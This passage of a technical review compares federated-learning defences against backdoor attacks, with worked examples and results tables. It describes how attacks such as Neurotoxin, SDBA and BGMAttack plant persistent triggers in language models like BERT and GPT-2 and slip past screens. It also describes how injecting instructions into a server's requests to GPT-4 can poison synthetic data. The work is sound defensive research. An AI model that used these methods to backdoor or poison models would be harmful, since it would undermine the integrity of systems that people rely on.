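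FLAME scales the noise automatically as updates shrink, which improves on earlier trial and error. But someone still has to choose $\lambda$, and the theory doesn't help because $\varepsilon$ is too large to be meaningful. The FLAME paper says that the server can determine the privacy budget empirically.

### Seven clients and two attacks

A small example shows where a combination helps. Seven clients each send an update with two coordinates. The first is useful for the main task and the second carries the backdoor. Five honest clients send

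$$(1.0, 0.2),\quad (0.9, -0.1),\quad (1.1, 0.1),\quad (1.0, -0.2),\quad (1.0, 0.0)$$

Their average is (1.0, 0), so together they don't push towards the backdoor. The two remaining clients are malicious. Both send (1.0, 7.0) in the far attack and (1.0, 0.3) in the close attack.

The screen is Multi-Krum, configured for two attackers and to keep five updates, so each update's score is based on its three nearest neighbours. The combined defence adds two steps from FLAME: it clips updates to the median length of all seven and adds noise with $\lambda = 0.001$. The table gives the second coordinate of the result, which should be zero.

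| Defence | Far attack | Close attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.0 | 0.086 |
| Clipping at 1.2 | 0.34 | 0.086 |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 0.18 |
| Multi-Krum, median clipping and noise | −0.002, give or take 0.001 | 0.176, give or take 0.001 |

In the far attack, each of the two malicious updates has length 7.07. Clipping shortens each to 1.2, with 1.19 in the second coordinate, so together they add 2.38/7 = 0.34 to that coordinate of the seven-client average. The attackers' Multi-Krum scores are about 94, while the honest clients' are at most 0.16, so Multi-Krum removes both attackers. The value in the last row is slightly negative because the median bound also shortens one honest update. If the screen had let these attackers through, clipping would have limited the damage.

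In the close attack, the malicious updates have length 1.04, shorter than one of the honest updates, so clipping at 1.2 changes nothing. The attackers are also identical to each other and very near the honest client at (1.0, 0.2), which gives them low scores:

| Update | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.04 | Yes |
| (1.0, 0.3), both attackers | 0.06 | Yes |
| (1.0, 0.0) | 0.08 | Yes |
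| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.09 | Yes |
| (0.9, −0.1) | 0.12 | No |
| (1.0, −0.2) | 0.16 | No |

Multi-Krum discards the two honest clients whose updates oppose the backdoor, so the backdoor shift is about twice as large as with no defence. Median clipping reduces the shift only from 0.18 to 0.176, and the noise is more than a hundred times too small to hide it. Hiding a shift of 0.18 would require a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.18, which would disturb the useful first coordinate just as much.

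FLAME's own screen compares directions instead of distances, but it would have little basis for separating the attackers here either. The honest updates point at angles of about −11, −6, 0, 5 and 11 degrees and the attackers' updates at 17, so there is no obvious gap between the attackers and the nearest honest client.

The example has only two coordinates, so it can't show what noise does across millions of weights, but it does show that two defences can make up for each other's weaknesses only if they fail on different attacks. Multi-Krum and clipping both limit how extreme an update can be, so both fail when the malicious update isn't extreme.

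### DeepSight

Rieger and colleagues objected that existing screens, including those in earlier combined defences, look for outliers and therefore exclude honest clients with unusual data. To avoid this, they designed DeepSight, which tries to infer what kind of data produced each update. It then clips the updates it accepts.

It uses three measurements:

- Threshold Exceedings examines how the weights of the model's output layer changed and estimates how uniform the client's training data was. An attacker who concentrates on the backdoor has unusually uniform data. A classifier uses this measurement to label each update as benign or suspicious.
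- Normalized update energies also come from changes in the output layer. They help the server to tell which clients trained on similar data.
- Division differences compare how the models' predictions changed.

The server then clusters clients that seem to have trained on similar data and takes a vote within each cluster. If enough members are suspicious, it rejects the whole cluster, including members that looked benign on their own. The server can also keep an honest client that it wrongly flagged if similar clients look benign. It doesn't reject an honest client just because its data is unusual.

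DeepSight's screen constrains the attacker more than FLAME's does, at least in principle. To look benign, the attacker has to mix in more varied clean data, which weakens the backdoor, and clipping prevents the attacker from scaling up the update to compensate. Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight stopped the leading attacks of the time with a negligible effect on accuracy. They assumed that fewer than half the clients were malicious and that the attacker knew the defence and all its settings.

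A likely weakness is that honest data can be uniform too. In McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment, most clients had only two of the ten digits. Such a client concentrates on a narrow task, much as an attacker does, and the vote won't protect it if similar clients all look suspicious.

DeepSight also requires a lot of computation. The server has no data, so it feeds random inputs to the models to compare their predictions. The version in *Venomancer* used 20,000 random inputs for each of three seeds, or 60,000 per client. With 100 clients, that is six million predictions per round. *FedGrad* (2023) criticises this computational burden and proposes screening on the last layer's gradient alone, which requires no predictions.

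Recent work still combines screening with clipping for much the same reason. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) describes FedDAB, which rejects a client if either of two scores is too far from the median. These checks can't detect malicious updates that are abnormally long, so the server also clips the accepted updates to their median length. Unlike FLAME, FedDAB calculates this median length without the rejected updates, so attackers could raise the clipping limit if enough of them pass the screening.

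### Other defences called hybrid

The term "hybrid" can also describe a defence that combines two ways of protecting privacy, rather than screening and perturbation. SelectiveShield, for example, combines homomorphic encryption with added noise. Li and colleagues assume that all clients are honest and that the danger comes from a server that tries to reconstruct clients' data from their updates. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Encrypting a whole model this way is slow, and adding noise to a whole model reduces accuracy, so Li and colleagues divide the weights into groups.

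Each client estimates which weights are most sensitive to its data. If enough clients agree on a weight, they all encrypt it. If a weight matters only to particular clients, those clients don't send it. Every other weight gets noise. Suppose three clients mark weights {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. If all must agree, they encrypt only weight 1. If two out of three are enough, they encrypt 1, 2 and 3.

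SelectiveShield may protect clients' data, but it doesn't check for malicious updates. An attacker could encrypt part of its poisoned update, and the server would add it to the sum like any other. SelectiveShield's results therefore don't measure how well a hybrid stops backdoors.

A third meaning is switching between aggregation rules. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from the observation that a server rarely knows which attack to expect. Their server runs several defences in every round and combines the results in one of two ways:

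- Hybrid-R needs a small clean dataset. The server tries out the update that each defence produces and keeps the one with the lowest loss on that dataset.
- Hybrid-NR needs no data. The server treats the outputs of the defences as if they were clients' updates and passes them to a final defence. This is normally FreqFed, which clusters updates after filtering out their high-frequency components.

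A hybrid defence's pool of candidates can include both screening-based and perturbation-based methods. Krum and FreqFed screen updates, while centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a running average of earlier rounds. But Hybrid-R uses only one defence's output in each round, so it doesn't necessarily both screen and perturb the same updates.

Yue and colleagues compared these methods with existing defences on activity data from phone sensors, images of clothing and CIFAR-10. They used 30 clients with non-IID data and a clean dataset of 100 examples. No defence was best against every attack. Centred clipping failed completely against an attack designed to exploit its running average. Another defence, Divide and Conquer, worked fairly well against untargeted attacks on the clothing images but was vulnerable to the backdoor attacks 3DFed and Neurotoxin.

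FreqFed resisted Neurotoxin and an untargeted attack separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other. Both hybrids handled this mixture better than any other defence in the comparison. Averaged over the attacks, they kept the change in test accuracy well below ten percentage points even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. These results are decent evidence for having more than one defence available when the attack is unknown or changes during training.

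The evidence is weaker for backdoors because Yue and colleagues defined an attack's impact as the change in test accuracy. A perfect backdoor would leave test accuracy unchanged, so its impact would be zero. Hybrid-R has the same limitation because it picks a result by its loss on 100 clean examples, and a model with a hidden backdoor can have a low loss on those examples.

Running several defences also takes longer. On CIFAR-10, Krum took 0.30 seconds, FreqFed 0.25, Hybrid-R 1.33 and Hybrid-NR 1.57, although the server could run the defences in parallel. Yue and colleagues designed an attack called TrapSetter, which searches near the expected model for the one that performs worst. Under Hybrid-R, it reduced accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points more than other attacks when at least 30% of clients were malicious.

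The close attack in the seven-client example shows why choosing among aggregation rules may not be enough. The plain average gives 0.086 in the backdoor coordinate, the median 0.10, Multi-Krum 0.18 and Krum 0.20. All four are wrong in the same direction, so a server that uses any of them, or their average, still moves towards the backdoor.

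## Which family stops more backdoors in direct comparisons

Published comparisons disagree about which family works better. In FLAME's original tests, the backdoor succeeded every time against Krum on all three tasks, whereas clipping and noise kept the attack success rate below 15%. In 2025, however, Kim and colleagues reported that screening consistently outperformed perturbation on language models.

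### Four attacks on two language models

Kim and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Malicious clients made up 10% of all clients in some runs and 20% in others, and they attacked from round 10 to round 30. If the server chose clients at random, these rounds had an average of one attacker in the 10% runs and two in the 20% runs.

The researchers trained BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once, to label film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They trained GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, to predict the next word or word fragment in Shakespeare. Both models date from before 2020 and are small by current standards.

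The four attacks achieve different things:

- BadNet makes the model respond to a fixed, rare trigger such as the meaningless string "cf". The model labels any review that contains it as positive.
- RIPPLe uses the same kind of trigger but makes the backdoor harder to remove by further training. It does this by keeping the backdoor from conflicting with the main task.
- BGMAttack works without a trigger word. A large language model paraphrases some of the training sentences, and the classifier learns to respond to that model's writing style.
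- Neurotoxin makes a backdoor last longer by storing it in weights that honest clients rarely change. On GPT-2, one version used rare tokens as the trigger and another used whole sentences containing profanity and hate speech.

The table gives the ASR with 10% malicious clients. (The dash marks a combination for which the article's text gives no number.)

| Model and attack | Norm clipping | Weak DP | Multi-Krum | FLAME |
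|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNet | 50% as soon as the attack began | 100% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| BERT, RIPPLe | Over 90% after round 15 | 100% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| BERT, BGMAttack | 61% on average | 61% on average | Below 50% | Below 50% |
| GPT-2, BadNet | 94% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, Neurotoxin with rare tokens | 94% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, Neurotoxin with sentences | 68% | – | About 70% | About 70% |

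The difference is very large against rare triggers. With 20% malicious clients, clipping and weak noise did even worse, and every successful attack on GPT-2 passed 90% in under five rounds.

Multi-Krum and FLAME did no better than clipping against the sentence trigger. The attack success rate reached 70% in under ten rounds. That is probably close to the maximum for this attack, because honest clients keep counteracting it. Kim and colleagues attribute the failure to how closely the malicious updates resemble honest ones. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, but neither step made a visible difference here.

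### Does screening consistently win?

Counting FLAME, a hybrid, as a screening defence doesn't change the overall result much, because Multi-Krum alone did about as well against every attack. But Multi-Krum is the only pure screening method in the comparison, so the result is limited evidence about screening defences in general.

The result for BGMAttack is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues count any ASR below 50%, the rate for random guessing, as a successful defence. But a trained classifier that is 92% accurate on negative reviews wrongly labels only 8% of them as positive. Their results suggest a similar baseline, since the ASR for BadNet and RIPPLe stayed below 10% with screening. An ASR of 45% would therefore suggest a working backdoor, but they would count it as a successful defence.

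The comparison may also understate how well perturbation can work. Kim and colleagues don't give the clipping bound, the noise level for weak differential privacy or the number of runs. A bound that is too loose has almost no effect, so readers can't tell whether clipping itself failed or the bound was poorly chosen. Their formula for weak differential privacy adds noise without clipping, which would not shrink a boosted update and might explain why weak differential privacy did worse than clipping on BERT.

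Kim and colleagues' clipping formula also has a problem. It divides the bound $C$ by the squared length of the update, whereas standard clipping divides by the length. With $C = 1$, their formula would shrink an update of length 10 to length 0.1 instead of 1. This may just be a mistake in the article, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

They also don't report main-task accuracy, so their results don't show which defence an operator should prefer.

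The number of runs matters because few clients take part in each round. With random selection and 10% malicious clients, about a third of rounds would have no attacker, so one run could easily have more attacks than another.

None of the four attacks was designed specifically to get past Multi-Krum or FLAME, so an attacker who knows the defence could succeed more often than these attacks did. Kim and colleagues call Neurotoxin adaptive because it avoids the weights that honest clients change, but it doesn't adjust its updates to pass a specific screen.

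### The cost of comparing updates

Kim and colleagues also measured aggregation time for GPT-2 Medium. A perturbation defence took 3.9 seconds, screening took 27.03 seconds (apparently with Multi-Krum) and FLAME took 63.20 seconds.

Kim and colleagues give the computational complexity of each defence, where $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $d$ is the number of weights in an update. Clipping computes the length of each update, so its work grows as $O(nd)$. Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates, so its work grows as $O(n^2d)$. With ten clients, Multi-Krum computes 45 distances, while clipping computes ten lengths. This ratio of 4.5 is reasonably close to the measured ratio of about seven.

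Under their own formulas, the overhead grows linearly with the number of weights, although they expect it to "grow exponentially" for models with billions of weights. Doubling the number of weights doubles the time for both families, so screening would still take about seven times as long as perturbation. The number of clients matters more, because doubling it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

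The last two columns below are scaled up from the measured times using these formulas, assuming that the comparisons account for all the screening time and that the server has enough memory.

| Defence | Complexity | Measured time | 7 billion weights, 10 clients | 355 million weights, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | $O(nd)$ | 3.9 s | 77 s | 39 s |
| Multi-Krum | $O(n^2d)$ | 27 s | 9 min | 50 min |
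| FLAME | $O(n^2d)$ | 63 s | 21 min | Just under 2 h |

Memory could become a problem sooner than computing time. At four bytes per weight, ten updates for GPT-2 Medium take about 14 GB, and ten for a model with seven billion weights take 280 GB. If clients send only LoRA updates, $d$ is hundreds of times smaller and both problems largely disappear.

Whether 27 seconds matters depends on how long the rest of the round takes. If clients need ten minutes to train and upload their updates, screening adds less than 5% to that time. In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues call this a trade-off between defence and communication efficiency, but these defences don't require clients to send any more data.

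### How long the backdoor lasts

Hyunil Kim, the corresponding author of that comparison, also worked on *SDBA*, a 2024 attack on language models designed to keep a backdoor working after the attackers leave. The attack changes only certain layers of the model, and in some of these it avoids the weights that honest training is likely to change most.

The main experiment trained an LSTM, an older type of language model, on Reddit posts from 8,000 clients. Ten clients took part in each round, one of them malicious, and the attack lasted for 100 rounds. The researchers then measured the backdoor's lifespan, or how many rounds it took for the ASR to fall below a threshold. (Their formula counts from the start of the attack, but their description and results only make sense if they counted from the end.)

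| Defence | Neurotoxin, until ASR fell below 50% | Neurotoxin, below 3% | SDBA, below 50% | SDBA, below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 118 | – | 166 |
| Norm clipping | 61 | 166 | 107 | 218 |
| Weak DP | 25 | 133 | 25 | 218 |
| Multi-Krum | 49 | 103 | 61 | 166 |
| FLAME | 55 | 78 | 62 | 162 |
| Norm clipping and Multi-Krum | 0 | 0 | 13 | 47 |

Neither family is clearly better at stopping backdoors. Among the defences used alone, weak noise brought the ASR below 50% fastest for both attacks, but Multi-Krum and FLAME brought it below 3% sooner, although Multi-Krum was no better than having no defence at that threshold for SDBA. Clipping combined with Multi-Krum was faster than any single defence at both thresholds and kept Neurotoxin's lifespan at zero.

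Both backdoors lasted longer with clipping alone than with no defence. One possible reason is that the *SDBA* attacker knows the bound and scales its update to exactly that length, which may lengthen the update. Clipping also shortens long honest updates, so honest clients may take longer to overwrite the backdoor.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 with a 30-round attack, but only with clipping and weak noise, because they considered that Multi-Krum and FLAME required too much computation. Without a defence, the ASR stayed above 50% for 391 rounds with Neurotoxin and 565 with SDBA. Clipping made little difference, with figures of 423 and 561. Weak noise reduced them substantially, to 188 and 380, but both backdoors still lasted far longer than the attack.

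Kim and colleagues' later timings suggest that screening GPT-2 was computationally feasible, at least on their hardware. The two papers would be easier to compare if *SDBA* had included it. *SDBA* reports that main-task accuracy stayed about the same with and without an attack, but it doesn't give separate figures for each defence.

### One attacker and two clipping bounds

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both families on images and gave the settings for each defence, which Kim and colleagues did not. They simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and started from a clean model. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so a single malicious client would take part about five times. They averaged the ASR over the next ten rounds.

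Their own attack, DOPA, searches for an image pattern that works as a trigger on several simulated clients' models at once, so that it is more likely to survive averaging. A3FL, an earlier attack, also optimises its trigger but doesn't simulate different clients in this way. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with data that is fairly similar across clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9).

| Attack | No defence | Clipping at 1.0 | Clipping at 0.1 | Clipping at 1.0 and noise | Krum | FLAME |
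|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, 10 attackers | 63.5% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A3FL, 1 attacker | 99.2% | 99.2% | 23.7% | 97.5% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| A3FL, 5 attackers | 100% | 100% | 79.4% | 100% | 7.9% | 17.9% |
| DOPA, 1 attacker | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 100% | 42.8% | 99.1% |

Both families stopped Neurotoxin in this image test, although it had succeeded against clipping in the language experiments. Screening was clearly better against A3FL, but clipping's performance depended heavily on the bound. Testing only the looser bound of 1.0 would have suggested that clipping does nothing against A3FL. With equal weights, an attacker chosen five times can shift the average by up to 0.5 in total at that bound, but by only 0.05 at a bound of 0.1.

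The tighter bound might also slow honest training. Qin and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because their accuracy table compares training with and without an attack under the same defence. The table measures how much the attack reduces accuracy on the main task, but not how much the defence itself does.

Krum may have screened out every malicious update in the DOPA test, despite the 42.8% ASR in the table. When Qin and colleagues applied a DOPA trigger to an unpoisoned model, the ASR was 50.4%, even though the model was 92.2% accurate on ordinary images. In some runs, Krum rejected every malicious update and the ASR was still 40–50%. The trigger exploited a weakness that the clean model already had, so excluding clients could not fix it.

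Krum did badly when the clients' data differed widely. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, a single A3FL attacker reached an ASR of 17.0% without a defence and 70.6% with Krum. The ASR was 13.3% with clipping at 1.0 and 11.8% with FLAME. Krum uses only one client's update in each round, so when it chooses the attacker's, no honest updates dilute the backdoor.

The ranking also changed with the model and the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has more varied images, Krum and FLAME both kept DOPA's ASR below 2%, compared with 90.5% for clipping. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a different type of image model, DOPA's ASR exceeded 98% against all three defences. In that setting, A3FL's ASR was 99.5% against FLAME and 37.7% against Krum. All these experiments used a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

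A3FL's results may be too high as well. *BackFed* found that the attack's official code allows pixel values that real images can't have, and that fixing this made the attack much weaker. Qin and colleagues tuned A3FL to reproduce its original results, so their version may have the same advantage.

### A backdoor that doesn't come from a client

Screening has nothing to exclude if every client is honest. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) studies a server that uses a large pretrained model to generate synthetic training data. The server trains its first shared model on this data and uses the data again in every round to combine what the clients have learned. An attacker who can insert instructions into the server's requests to the pretrained model can poison the synthetic data without controlling any client.

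The researchers generated news text with GPT-4 and images with DALL-E. A fifth of the examples in each non-target class contained the trigger. The table shows the ASR with ten clients (five for CIFAR-100), all of which took part in every round. The figures in brackets are the loss of main-task accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and noise | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
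| CIFAR-10, IID | 93.8% | 72.4% (3.1) | 80.2% (15.3) | 93.4% (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 92.1% | 71.1% (0.7) | 69.3% (18.5) | 83.7% (44.4) |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 83.4% | 45.5% (3.8) | 43.7% (4.0) | 79.2% (12.7) |
| AG News, IID | 76.1% | 71.3% (2.1) | 40.3% (11.5) | 75.2% (1.1) |
| AG News, non-IID | 71.0% | 66.8% (0.8) | 38.8% (9.0) | 69.9% (0.5) |

In tests by Li and colleagues, perturbation worked better than screening but did not stop the attack. Clipping had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Krum in all 16 image settings. On news text, noise roughly halved the ASR but lowered accuracy by about ten points. Krum made little difference to the backdoor, and with non-IID images it also badly damaged performance on the main task. The researchers aimed to keep the accuracy loss within ten points, but several defences exceeded this.

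Clipping helped even though all the clients' updates were honest, and it is unclear why. Krum may have done worse because it uses only one client's update in each round, which discards most of the clean training that might otherwise remove the backdoor. The result provides little evidence about which family works better against malicious clients, but it does show that an operator who relies on screening clients is still exposed to poisoned data on the server.

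### Where the comparisons agree

The most recent comparison, *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), supports screening with some reservations. It tested defences with 15% malicious clients, each of which poisoned a quarter of its data. With a central server, Multi-Krum and FLAME kept the ASR at around 16–21%, and the backdoor didn't persist after the attack. Clipping, weak noise and DeepSight had ASRs of up to 84%. Accuracy was at least 94% with every defence, so Multi-Krum and FLAME kept ASRs low without ruining the model's accuracy.

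DeepSight also screens updates, so screening doesn't guarantee a good result. Bouchiha and colleagues also tested federated learning without a central server, where each client combines models from its neighbours. The defences often failed in this setting, even when only 15% of clients were malicious, and especially when the clients' data differed. In the standard setup, each of the 20 clients could compare only ten neighbours' models, whereas a central server can compare all the updates in a round.

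These results broadly agree with Kim and colleagues' tests of rare triggers and Qin and colleagues' tests of A3FL on similar client data. When malicious updates stand out, Krum or Multi-Krum and FLAME usually stop more backdoors than loose clipping or weak noise. The evidence doesn't extend to perturbation in general, since Qin and colleagues got much better results with a tighter clipping bound. The noise in these three comparisons was also weak or fixed in advance, so the results don't show how noise calibrated to a small $\varepsilon$ would have performed.

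Across the studies, screening also becomes less reliable when malicious updates look ordinary, as with the sentence trigger on GPT-2, or when honest updates vary widely, as when Krum failed against A3FL on very uneven data. Clipping at 1.0 did better than Krum against A3FL on that data, but it hardly lowered the ASR compared with no defence.

The training setup can matter as much as the choice of defence. *BackFed* points out that some studies let an attacker take part in only one round, while others have all attackers take part continuously. Whether malicious clients share the same poisoned dataset also affects how well an attack works and how long it lasts, but most papers ignore this.

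Another example is the learning rate, which determines how far a client's weights move at each training step. *DROP* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that FLAME performed reasonably well in some configurations but failed against attacks that exploited low learning rates. A lower rate generally produces smaller updates, so malicious clients are harder to tell from honest ones. Kim and colleagues don't give their clients' learning rates, so their experiment can't show whether FLAME's 0% ASR against rare triggers would hold at lower learning rates.

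## Whether combining the families closes the gap each leaves

In the seven-client example, Multi-Krum and clipping both missed the close attack because they only limit extreme updates. In *Hammer and Anvil* (September 2025, since revised), Fenaux and colleagues argue that this is a general problem with combined defences, and that FLAME joins defences that share a weakness. They propose adding a different kind of defence, which tries to remove the backdoor from the shared model after aggregation.

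### Far attacks, close attacks and the gap between them

An attack's deviation, $\delta_{\text{dev}}$, is the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious update. Fenaux and colleagues sort defences into two types by the deviations each type can handle.

Type 1 includes both norm clipping, a perturbation defence, and Krum, a screening defence. The first proposition is that Type 1 defences work better as malicious updates deviate further from honest ones. Distant updates are easier to distinguish from those of an honest majority, and an attacker gains nothing by making an update longer than the clipping bound.

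Type 2 consists of removal methods. The server trains the aggregated model $w$ further on a small clean dataset, which gives a model $w_{\text{clean}}$, and moves the shared model part or all of the way towards it:

$$w' = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,w_{\text{clean}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

The second proposition is that this step can bring the shared model closer to one trained only on clean data when the deviation is smaller. Removing a stronger backdoor takes more fine-tuning, and longer training on the server's own few examples may make the model lose more of what it learned from the clients.

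Fenaux and colleagues infer that every Type 1 defence has a threshold $\delta_1$ above which it stops any backdoor, and that every Type 2 defence has a threshold $\delta_2$ below which it removes any backdoor. An attacker who faces one defence of each type can then succeed only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta_{\text{dev}} \le \delta_1$$

If $\delta_2$ is larger than $\delta_1$, no deviation satisfies this and the gap is closed. They conjecture that some pair of defences achieves this.

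Fenaux and colleagues think FLAME doesn't combine defences that close each other's gaps. Its clustering removes updates that point in an unusual direction and its clipping shrinks long ones, so a malicious update with an ordinary direction and length gets through both. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to handle such updates, but Fenaux and colleagues think the noise only helps when there are few attackers. They are probably right about FLAME's usual settings, in which the noise is too weak to cancel a change that several attackers make together.

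The two propositions rest on informal arguments and don't describe clipping well. A screen may catch every update beyond some distance, but clipping shortens those updates and lets them through. Unless the clipping bound is very tight, there may be no deviation above which clipping stops the backdoor.

The deviation also leaves out how many attackers there are. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and the server takes a plain average, the attackers move the result away from the honest average by

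$$\frac{m}{n}\,\delta_{\text{dev}}$$

Suppose fine-tuning can undo a shift of up to 0.1 in the averaged model, and a screen catches any client update that deviates by more than 1. If one client in 20 is an attacker, fine-tuning can undo deviations of up to 2, so the combined defences leave no gap. If eight are attackers, it can undo deviations only up to 0.25, and anything between 0.25 and 1 gets past both defences. The thresholds therefore can't be fixed properties of the defences, because the deviation that fine-tuning can undo depends on the proportion of attackers.

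### What happened when they added fine-tuning

Fenaux and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 image model and 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The attacker had full information, including every honest update in the round. The researchers counted a defence as broken when the attack success rate reached 50%, and averaged the results over three runs.

The removal step adapts super-fine-tuning, a method from centralised training that varies the learning rate on a special schedule. In federated models, its high initial learning rate often destroyed the weights, so the adapted version clips the gradients during the server's fine-tuning, which is separate from clipping clients' updates. The server had 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training set and slightly fewer than the average client had.

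The table gives the smallest number of attackers that broke each defence, with the ASR and main-task accuracy at that number. If eight attackers didn't break a defence, the figures are for eight. Multi-Metrics screens updates by combining three measures of distance and keeps the best-scoring 30%. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups, then takes the median of those averages for each weight.

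| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | ASR / accuracy | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% / 87.9% | 4 | 67.9% / 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% / 83.5% | 2 | 84.7% / 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% / 78.9% | More than 8 | 26.9% / 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% / 76.2% | More than 8 | 35.5% / 79.6% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% / 82.2% | More than 8 | 13.7% / 74.9% |
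| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 87.5% / 79.0% | – | – |

Two attackers achieved an attack success rate of 55.61% against FLAME, just over the limit, and eight achieved 98.25%. With fine-tuning added, eight attackers achieved only 13.7%. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single attacker, so neither defence could have produced this result by itself. This is good evidence for combining defences that fail on different attacks.

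The deviation theory doesn't explain why only some of the combinations worked. Every row pairs a Type 1 defence with a Type 2 defence, but clipping and median-of-means failed. The three that worked, Krum, Multi-Metrics and FLAME, all exclude whole clients. Clipping and median-of-means only limit what each client can do, so attackers can increase their combined influence by adding clients. The division between perturbation and screening therefore accounts for a difference that the deviation theory doesn't, although a handful of combinations on one dataset isn't enough to confirm this.

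The three successful combinations also worked against eight attackers in two further tests. On non-IID CIFAR-10 (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), the ASR was 12.6% for FLAME with fine-tuning, 19.9% for Krum and 37.9% for Multi-Metrics. On handwritten digits with a smaller model, the figures were 21.8%, 11.7% and 37.1%.

The combinations reduce accuracy by more than Fenaux and colleagues suggest when they call the loss minimal. With eight attackers and no defence, the CIFAR-10 model was 84.6% accurate, five to ten percentage points more than with the three successful combinations. Some of this loss comes from the original defences. Adding fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about five points for FLAME and about four for Krum, but raised it by one for Multi-Metrics.

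In their introduction, they also count 13 defences as broken by at most four clients, but they tested only seven, including their own fine-tuning method and a variant of median-of-means. They expect the other six, which include AlignIns, MARS and MASA, to fail because these defences rely on similar principles to Krum and Multi-Metrics. This is plausible for AlignIns, but MARS and MASA examine how a model behaves, so it is less obvious that results for distance-based screens carry over to them.

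### A weaker attacker

Few real attackers have full information. *BackFed* tested defences against a more ordinary attacker, who controls 10% of the clients but knows neither the other clients' updates nor the aggregation rule. For CIFAR-10, the server picked 10 of 100 clients each round. The attack lasted 300 rounds.

Krum did much better against this attacker. For a simple fixed trigger, it held the ASR to 5.1%, compared with 58.2% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum held it to 12.2%, although the server in that test was given the exact number of malicious updates each round. A defence that fails against a full-information attacker can therefore still be useful.

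This reply supports FLAME and clipping less. Clipping reduced the ASR only to 48.9%. With FLAME it was 84.2%, higher than with no defence, and FLAME's screen caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates. Two optimised triggers, A3FL and IBA, also defeated nearly every defence. Against Multi-Krum, A3FL's ASR was 60.5% and IBA's was 100%. IBA's trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before any client had poisoned the model. As with DOPA, screening clients can't fix such a weakness in the clean model, and fine-tuning may not either.

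Weaker attackers can also break FLAME, so the strength of Fenaux and colleagues' attacker isn't a good reason to dismiss their criticism of it. The attacker's strength is a better reason not to abandon Krum based on results with one attacker in 20.

### Where the clean data comes from

*BackFed* objects on privacy grounds to any defence that needs clean data on the server. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the dataset can be small and could come from a trusted client, public sources or users who volunteer. They found that using more than 4% of the training data added almost no benefit. The server also doesn't need to know the trigger to decide when to stop. In all 12 cases they checked, the epoch with the highest main-task accuracy was also the best one that kept the ASR below 50%.

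The reply works well for 20 hospitals, one of which might let the server use its data, but less well for phones. In Sun and colleagues' digit dataset, 4% would be about 13,500 images, or all the data from 135 people. A smaller share might be enough, but the fine-tuning data also has to resemble what all the clients hold, and the server can't easily check that.

CLIP-Fed, the method proposed in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), generates the server's images instead of using client data. It first screens the clients' models by clustering, much as FLAME does. After aggregation, it retrains the shared model on the generated images, with CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, as the teacher. In each image, the server adds noise to the frequencies that backdoor triggers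 tend to disturb, so the model learns to ignore such disturbances.

With 100 clients and non-IID data, CLIP-Fed reduced the ASR of a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10 to 2.8%, compared with 3.6% for FLAME and 96.1% for plain averaging. The two defences differed more in accuracy, at 81.5% for CLIP-Fed and 70.8% for FLAME. CLIP-Fed was also more accurate than plain averaging, which reached 78.9%, so CLIP probably helped the model learn the main task, in addition to removing the backdoor. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, the ASR was 4.9% for CLIP-Fed and 10.6% for FLAME.

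These results suggest that clean client data isn't always necessary, at least for images that a general model handles well. CLIP may perform much worse on network traffic or scans from an unusual medical device. Generated data can also carry a backdoor, as in the experiments with GPT-4 and DALL-E.

CLIP-Fed provides little evidence on whether combining the families closes the gap each leaves, because Gai and colleagues didn't adapt their attacks to the defence. Each of their ablations removed part of the retraining but kept the clustering, so the results don't show whether the method needs both types of defence.

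FLAME's ASR of 3.6% here is hard to reconcile with the 84.2% in *BackFed*, because both tests used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and simple triggers. One likely reason for the difference is how much data the attackers poisoned. They poisoned 20 of every 64 examples in *BackFed*, while Gai and colleagues studied poisoning rates of 60% to 100% and appear to have used 100% in some of their main tests. The deviation theory explains why this would matter, since heavier poisoning moves an update further from the honest ones and makes it easier to separate by clustering.

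### What "undefeated" covers

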